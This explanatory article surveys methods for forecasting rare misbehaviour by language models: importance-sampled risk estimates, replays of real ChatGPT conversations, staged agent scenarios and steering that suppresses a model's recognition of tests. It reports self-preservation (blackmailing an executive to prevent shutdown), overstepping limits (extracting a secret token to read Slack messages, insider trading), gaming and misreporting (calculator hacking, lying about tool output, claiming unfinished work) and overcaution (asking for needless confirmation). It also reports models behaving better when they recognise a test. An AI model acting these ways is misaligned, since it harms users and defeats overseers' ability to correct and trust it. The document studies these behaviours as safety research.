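Angell and colleagues also used the risk estimates for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk among samples from the other 70%. They measured the share of the first group that exceeded a given level of risk, then used it to calculate the chance that at least one new query would exceed that level. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request had paraphrases in both groups. Risks for queries on new subjects would be harder to predict. This calculation also can't predict risks higher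 than any in the first group, whereas the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues can. Angell and colleagues suggest that their risk estimates could improve those forecasts.

### Why it doesn't matter that no prompt matches the steered state

Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt puts a model into the same internal state as adding a steering vector does. Steering is still a way to learn what the model does by itself, because the estimate doesn't use activations. The weights in the estimate depend only on the text of the answer and the probability each model assigns to it. The original model can also write that text from its own ordinary states, and p is the probability that it will.

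Steering only serves to find harmful answers to weigh, and Angell and colleagues mention that prompting or fine-tuning the model could do the same. If steering puts the model into a strange state and it writes something the original almost never would, that answer gets a tiny weight and barely affects the estimate. The strange state is a problem only when it stops the steered model from writing the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give. The estimate is then poor because it relies on too few useful samples, as in the example with the stronger push.

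Unnatural states are a bigger problem for methods that sample activations directly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often random inputs make small models produce a given next token. They fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs cause, then search it in steps for activations that lead to the token. The fitted distribution can include states that no input produces, and the method has no weight to correct for this. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that a mismatch between the fitted and real distributions can bias their estimates.

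### Where the estimates are weakest

The method needs white-box access, both to steer the model and to calculate the probability of each answer. The developer of a hosted model has this access, but outside testers usually don't. Angell and colleagues hope that later versions will need only the ability to write the start of a model's answer and read its token probabilities. The estimate applies only to the sampling settings used. If a company's software excludes improbable tokens, for example, the real risk may be lower.

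A mistake by the judge can matter even more here than in an ordinary test. Suppose a request has a true risk of one in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags one stock refusal among 500 steered answers. If the original model gives that refusal 90% of the time and the proposal gives it 40% of the time, the refusal has a weight of 2.25. The mistake then adds 0.0045 to the estimate, 45 times the true risk. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their brute-force estimates, so comparing the two methods wouldn't reveal mistakes that both share.

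The brute-force figures are too imprecise to check the smallest risks. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a risk of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With one harmful answer, the interval runs from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, a range of more than 200-fold. For another request, the estimated risk for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

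In the comparison with brute force, Angell and colleagues also raised any estimate below one in a million to that value, and excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. The exclusion left only about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. So there is least evidence for the safest models, where direct sampling is least practical.

Their measure of error treats an estimate ten times too low as no worse than one ten times too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably worry more about the underestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when the estimate is zero. In their experiments, the choice of penalty changed which method scored best.

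Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. The formula extends to reasoning models, but the weight must then include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the final answer. This may add thousands of tokens over which the two models can differ. Longer conversations also need a simulated user to reply to each answer.

Another limitation is that Angell and colleagues chose requests likely enough to cause misbehaviour that direct sampling could check the results. They say a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of drawing a sycophantic or hallucinated answer. Like Xun and colleagues, they suggest having a model of ordinary users write the prompts.

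## Replaying real conversations before release

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use records of what real users wrote instead of a model of ordinary users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They took people's conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often that reply was harmful or dishonest. This estimates the rate R(D) for a reference distribution D that closely resembles real use.

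### How a replay works

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for a travel plan, gets one, and then asks what the train costs. The researchers keep the conversation through the question about the train, delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write its own answer. They choose the stopping points at random from the user messages in recent traffic, so each subject comes up about as often as it does in that traffic.

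An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the final list, the researchers write instructions for a grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, which labels only the last reply in each conversation. The share of replies it flags is the forecast rate for that kind. Once the new model is public, the same grader labels its real replies, and the researchers compare the rate it finds with the forecast.

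Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 in two weeks of March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and personal information. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could contain too few such people.

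### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. The table shows incidents per 100,000 replies for six of the 20.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
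|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best on lying about tools. The rate of such lies tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. For fabricated facts, the replay predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

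OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches studied, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a forecast of no change can also have a low median error. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error is a factor of 1.47 for the replay and 1.53 for a forecast that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. Five of the replay's 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which made the model look safer than it was.

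Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the replay would beat the no-change forecast. The replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average, so the data didn't support this hypothesis. The second was that the replay would beat forecasts based on difficult prompts, and it narrowly did (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in those forecasts after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate above about 0.003%, and their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none.

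The timing also weakens the claim to have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour before its release. The researchers registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them on 20 April 2026 with forecasts from a more realistic version of the replay. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day, so the new forecasts were still blind. The original forecasts didn't clearly beat either rival.

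The replay came closer than the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. However, the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI's existing safety tests include sets of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the difficult harassment prompts, but 0.063% of its real replies were harassment, a rate about 330 times lower. For sexual content, the rate in real use was about 60 times lower. For non-violent crime, the unsafe rate was 0.0% on the difficult prompts and 0.011% in real use.

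No single factor converts one kind of rate into the other, so Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each subject, relating the logarithm of the real rate to that of the difficult-prompt rate. Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting its size. The researchers compared the two methods on 13 changes in disallowed content of at least 1.5-fold, pooled over three launches. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts for seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model's measured unsafe rate on those prompts was 0.0%, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and the difficult prompts on seven, a difference that could be chance with so few cases.

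### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a new way, using its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted.

Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations, using GPT-5.1 to continue them, and found that their automated audit would have caught the behaviour before release. GPT-5.1 could produce the behaviour even if the earlier model's replies didn't contain it. The researchers call this limited evidence that the audit can find new problems, because the behaviour was fairly common and is the only new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic from these launches.

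Calculator hacking was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay software, the simulated tools or chance. This remaining difference explained most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched real conditions perfectly, using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

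They suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better.

### How often a replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a staged test can understate how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues checked replays with GPT-5.2 for this problem in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

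| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column measures how easily a model can spot a test when asked to look for one. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Some real users also quiz the model or bring it their homework, which probably explains most of the 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests.

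Replayed conversations scored slightly lower than real ones on all three measures. A reply under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors are responsible, since they can make a model suspicious and may occur less often in a replay.

GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations here. In a forecast, the candidate model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and the difference in style could itself be a clue.

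### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than regenerating a chat reply, because the agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files, servers and network services as they were at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the response to each command. They gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent repeats a command from the original session, the simulator can return the original result. It can also run a command on the copied code and report what happens.

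They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. A judge model had to pick the real ending to a session over a simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched the real ones. The replays predicted that its successor, GPT-5.5, would be more misaligned in most categories.

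OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer comparison on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 replays by Astra (0.063%) and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged replays, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra also had fewer minor flags overall than Sol, although it searched for credentials more often.

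The replays were less convincing this time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. Because several different models produced the original sessions, OpenAI gives more weight to the judge test, in which Astra's simulated sessions passed as real 42.6% of the time. But that test measures whether another model can spot the simulation, while the 9.6% comes from Astra's own reasoning. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring only if the models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

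### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with the real-world rates of misalignment.

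For the three launches that Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying such data can show roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but it often puts two models in the wrong order.

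Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. But Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of their WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

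A public dataset also allows comparisons between models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may therefore contain some information about more dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation for this agreement, that common faults such as hallucination largely determine both scores.

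### What 100,000 clean replies can rule out

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds no failures of some kind. The earlier rule that n clean draws put the rate below about 3/n comes from finding the rate p at which such a result has only a 5% chance. Here that means solving (1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 3/100,000

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A billion conversations, counting one reply from each, could still contain up to 30,000 failures. To lower that upper limit to one failure, the developer would need about three billion replays without a failure.

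The bound also assumes that the grader never misses a failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 60,000.

Unknown kinds of failure are harder to rule out, because an audit may miss something that occurs only once or twice. For their third hypothesis, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, this gave a threshold of 0.00286%. They needed seven times as many conversations to get about the same limit as the example above.

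In the coding replays, the monitor has a higher severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at that level in 54,218 tasks. By the same arithmetic, the true rate for each model could still be about one in 18,000.

### Attackers, new uses and rare disasters

A replay records how the model answers one fixed message, but an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. The logs contain some jailbreaks, but people wrote those for older models. The logs won't include a prompt that works only on the new model, or a suffix that somebody publishes a month after release. The rate in replays can therefore be low even when K, the least effort an attacker needs, is very low.

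Ordinary users also change what they do when a model improves. This mattered fairly little for GPT-5.4, since the older conversations accounted for an error of at most about 2.5-fold. In early experiments, simulating several more turns brought no meaningful improvement. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, which suggests replaying the most recent conversations available.

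*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a jump. OpenAI reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved during internal use in ways that its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Records of shorter tasks may contain few situations in which a model has days to look for a way around a restriction.

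The other major gap is rare, severe harm. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour found in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, much like the importance sampling described earlier. This would extend the method to rarer failures, as long as old conversations can trigger them.

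OpenAI presents replays as "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a model) and targeted analysis of rare risks. It considers conventional tests better for rare but severe harms, and replays better for the range of problems ordinary traffic is likely to produce. The system card for Astra accordingly reports results from difficult prompts and jailbreak attacks as well as replayed coding tasks.

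## Staged agent scenarios and models that recognise a test

Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something drastic, so researchers learn little from replaying them about what it would do given that chance. They therefore write scenarios that provide it. The best-known comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models at a fictional company could resort to blackmail.

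### A fictional company and a planned shutdown

In one staged scenario, a model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and that the model will be shut down at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody asks the model to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. In a run quoted by VentureBeat, Claude wrote to the executive and threatened to send details of the affair to the board unless he cancelled the shutdown.

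Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rate as 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme variation, the model could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him. Anthropic later added scenes in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and several models from other developers consistently acted unethically in those scenes too.

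Each blackmail rate is close to a query-level risk, because it describes repeated runs of one scene. To make a forecast from it, an evaluator would also need to know how often a deployed model encounters a similar scene. Suppose such a scene arises once in 100 million working sessions, while a milder one, in which the model misbehaves only 1% of the time, arises once in 10,000. The milder failure would then happen about 100 times as often.

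Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the scenes as artificial stress tests for models and says the company had never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use. It treats the result as an early sign of weaknesses that might matter when models work with a lot of autonomy, and does not present the rates as forecasts. The study's supplementary material also says that the scene put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal.

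### The charge of contrivance

Critics have emphasised that acknowledgement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself runs tests for scheming, and they say they take the risk seriously.

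A language model responds to the text it is given, so whoever writes that text influences the output. In the blackmail scenario, the writers gave the model a goal, blocked the harmless ways of reaching it and left compromising emails where the model would read them. A model trained to follow instructions and continue stories might write the threat only because it fits the story. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an actor playing a gangster. Even if the performance is convincing, the audience can't infer from it how the actor behaves at home.

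They also argue that many results seem threatening because of the cover story. When a prompt gives a model two conflicting goals, such as answering as many questions as possible and shutting itself down, the model may waver between them. A model told to recommend one dessert, then told that another is better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would find that threatening. An experimenter who hasn't tried the harmless version can't tell whether the shutdown affected the result.

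The way researchers develop these scenes strengthens the objection. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) say in *Propensity Inference* that the first versions of their scenes typically drew no misbehaviour, so they modified the scenes until some appeared. They note that the blackmail study lists similar adjustments. Such a scene is the result of a search, like a jailbreak suffix, except that people did the searching and the result reads like English. If a patient writer can find a scene that gets a model to do almost anything, blackmail in one such scene is no evidence of a particular drive for self-preservation.

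### What the scene still establishes

Some researchers who stage these scenarios accept that limit. In an earlier study, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip, then lied to its manager about it. The researchers called this an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how often it would happen in practice. Summerfield and colleagues approve of such caveats but point out that others tend to omit them when citing the work.

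The blackmail finding is quite strong evidence that models can show this behaviour. The prompt is readable and doesn't ask for blackmail, and it led to blackmail most of the time in models from five companies, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. The behaviour would be harmful even if the models were only playing a part, because an assistant that acts out a blackmail story with a real email account will send a real threat.

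The finding doesn't show how common the behaviour is or why the model does it. To find out, researchers need more scenes that differ from the first in known ways. The blackmail study helped with this too, because three of the UK AI Security Institute's later environments adapt its material and Anthropic developed the study's scenes into a standard test for new models.

### Newer models pass, for reasons that are hard to separate

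Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the enlarged set of scenes on each model, half of them with extended thinking, which lets the model reason in writing before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice without extended thinking and never in the roughly 26,000 runs with it. For prompts like those in the set, this puts its rate of deceptive action with extended thinking below roughly 0.012%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the evaluation.

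A perfect score could mean that the models have become better behaved in general, that they have learned to handle this particular kind of scene, or that they recognise it as a test.

There is evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to those in the evaluation sharply reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment that the training hadn't covered. Tim Hua, who has researched steering models out of their test behaviour, points to a passage in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card which says that Sonnet 4.5's training included scenes of this sort; Opus 4.5's training did not.

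Anthropic withheld the full results of these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage of the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The tests were many similar variants of three scenes, so Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised the variants it didn't remark on, and did not trust the results. This similarity also weakens the 0.012% limit for Sonnet 4.5, since 26,000 variants of a few scenes are much less informative than 26,000 unrelated scenes.

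Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 deceived strategically in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models. But this version referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Apollo couldn't rule out that recognising the test partly explained its honesty. The AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times as often as Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.1 did so 3.3 times as often. The institute warns that only the comparison between models is meaningful, because the absolute rates come from scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour.

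Newer models still fail some staged tests, although blackmail has disappeared. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

### Changing one thing at a time in many scenes

Järviniemi and colleagues, mostly from the AI Security Institute, designed *Propensity Inference* partly in response to the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They built 11 environments in which a model can do something people would object to, though much of this behaviour is far milder than blackmail. In one, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system. In another, an assistant that screens a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers call such behaviour "unsanctioned"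 rather than misaligned, because a model might do these things without having values that differ from ours.

They then defined 12 factors and built nearly all of them into every environment. Six are strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that calculates how to reach its goals. The other six are non-strategic. For each run, a program set the factors at random and independently of one another. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

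log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is the starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of a factor's setting. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 50. If a conflict of goals doubles them and a warning against misbehaviour divides them by four, the odds become 1 to 100.

Working with odds makes small and large rates comparable. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, although the increases are 1, 17 and 2 percentage points.

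The comparison also partly addresses the objection that the scenario is contrived. If a model resists shutdown in a carefully written scene, it may have some tendency towards self-preservation, or the scene may just be good at getting models to misbehave. Removing only the threat helps to separate these explanations, because the threat itself should make a difference only under the first.

Removing a threat from a scene shows whether the threat caused the misbehaviour only if the researchers haven't already tuned the scene with the threat in it. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 wordings of a scene with a threat, running each ten times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 10% with or without the threat. There is a 77% chance that the best wording will show a rate of at least 30%. If the experimenter keeps that wording, removes the threat and runs the scene again, the rate will probably fall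 back towards 10%, and the threat will appear to have caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To reduce it, they tested each revision of a scene on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, instead of on the combination they expected to work best.

### What moved the models

| Factor | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt gives the model a goal | Strategic | Among the largest effects |
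| The model's goals conflict with people's | Strategic | Among the largest effects |
| The model faces replacement or restriction | Strategic | Direction less consistent |
| The model's reasoning is said to be private | Strategic | Direction less consistent |
| People will review the model's actions | Strategic | Weak and inconsistent |
| The misbehaviour would achieve its purpose | Strategic | Small |
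| Instruction not to act against people's wishes | Non-strategic | Among the largest effects |
| Instruction to act alone or to consult people | Non-strategic | Among the largest effects |
| Instruction on how to reason | Non-strategic | Fairly consistent with the instruction |
| Amount of irrelevant material | Non-strategic | Differs between developers |
| Date of the scene | Non-strategic | No consistent pattern |
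| Label placed around the model's reasoning | Non-strategic | Very small |

Goals had the most consistent effects. Among the cases where giving a model a goal or creating a conflict had a clear effect in a particular environment, misbehaviour increased in 92%. The blackmail study also found that conflicts and threats mattered, and this agreement suggests that its result was not specific to one scenario.

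To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the regression's fit. If A is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone and C the improvement from all 12, then the strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

With A = 60, B = 50 and C = 100, the share is 55%. The actual share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

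The figure depends on which factors count as strategic, and the researchers describe that as a judgement call. They count a goal in the system prompt as strategic, but Summerfield and colleagues might well call its effect instruction-following. Since it was one of the strongest factors, moving it to the other group would probably lower the share.

A more direct sign of strategy would be models misbehaving less when the misbehaviour couldn't succeed. An agent that hides a message to avoid being shut down has no reason to hide it if the shutdown will happen anyway. But whether the misbehaviour could succeed had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take that as some evidence that the models were responding more to the prominent elements of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that their scenes often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, while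 the clues about success were subtler, and that they don't know what the models believed about their chances.

The only trend they found among the strategic factors was that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicting goals. Even this trend may have a harmless explanation. The effect was especially large for three Claude 4.5 models in an environment where an employee asks for an urgent email about buying computer chips. When the goals conflicted, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as a failure to follow the request.

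In this study, features of the situation that a schemer would care about changed what models did, but so did plain instructions, and whether misbehaving would work had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues say their work gives no direct evidence about scheming. Their environments also still came from a search for misbehaviour, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

### Bloom and the frequency of a behaviour over generated scenes

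Writing 11 environments by hand takes a lot of work, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates the process. A researcher describes a behaviour and can add example transcripts. One language model then interprets the description and writes scenes meant to elicit the behaviour. Another plays the user and simulates the results of any tools in each scene, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

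Gupta and colleagues measured 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 scenes for each model and behaviour. A developer can learn much more from these results than from a single scene, since a model that misbehaves in 60 of 100 varied scenes has a broader problem than one that misbehaves in only one.

Nobody knows the true frequency of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to show one of ten odd traits, comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Across 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

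The elicitation rate is partly an attack success rate, because the scenes aim to provoke the behaviour and the model running a scene keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. It doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The rate is measured over whatever the chosen models write from the researcher's description, and Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who cites a rate should cite the settings with it. For example, they instructed one model to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. With most models running the scenes, its score was about 6 points higher than the ordinary model's, but with GPT-5 running them it was only about 1 point higher.

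The self-preservation scenes started from a transcript of the blackmail study, so they may be contrived in some of the same ways.

Comparisons between models are more robust, though not completely. Gupta and colleagues varied the settings of a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when asked to judge neutrally. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all the settings, but the order of the other three depended considerably on how much the model that wrote the scenes reasoned.

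In Bloom's scenarios too, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they were in a test. In the self-preference test, removing transcripts that were unrealistic or invalid, or in which Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness, slightly raised its measured rate of self-preference.

### Steering a model away from the thought of a test

Dropping the transcripts in which a model mentions a test helps only if the model always mentions its suspicions. Williams and colleagues avoided most of this problem by replaying real conversations, which GPT-5.2 mistook for tests about as rarely as live ones. Staged scenarios can't easily be made as realistic, because a company where an executive having an affair is the only obstacle to the model's survival looks like a test. Anthropic instead tried to suppress the model's internal recognition that it was being tested.

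The researchers began with 14 vectors that might represent the model's recognition of a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered Sonnet 4.5 against each vector at every token, and counted how often it mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved.

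The main test set had 100 synthetic honeypots, scenes that give the model a chance to do something seriously wrong. The table compares this set with two others.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, most effective vector | Sonnet 4 misbehaves, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
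| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In the honeypots, every vector reduced mentions of a test, but most produced misbehaviour in only 1% to 5% of scenes or in none. The research sabotage set had 50 prompts, so a few per cent there means one or a few failures. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often in the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did.

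Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models but not all of it. The comparison with Sonnet 4 supports this, especially on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4.5 with steering failed a few times in 50, far below Sonnet 4's 40%. However, Sonnet 4 ran without steering. If it also recognised some of the tests, its measured failure rate is too low, and the real improvement could be larger than the table shows.

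### Were the vectors special?

Korznikov and colleagues showed that steering a model in random directions can make it answer harmful requests, so a rise in misbehaviour after steering might have nothing to do with whether the model recognises a test. Anthropic checked this by steering along ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the deliberately selected ones. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the selected ones did, and none caused misbehaviour in the honeypots.

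Random features are a better control than random noise, because each feature tends to represent some concept. But with only ten of them, there would be a 60% chance of finding none that caused misbehaviour even if one unrelated feature in 20 did. Their lengths also matched only those of the chosen features. The vectors from contrasting prompts had various lengths, so some may have pushed the model harder than the random features did.

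Some vectors could also mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, so that removing one removes the other. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the contrasting prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" raises a related doubt. Suppressing it may just make the model slower to question what it is told, without making it believe that a scene is real. When this feature was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 kept production at its maximum while managing a mine that was poisoning villages downstream.

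### Ordinary behaviour or an unusual state

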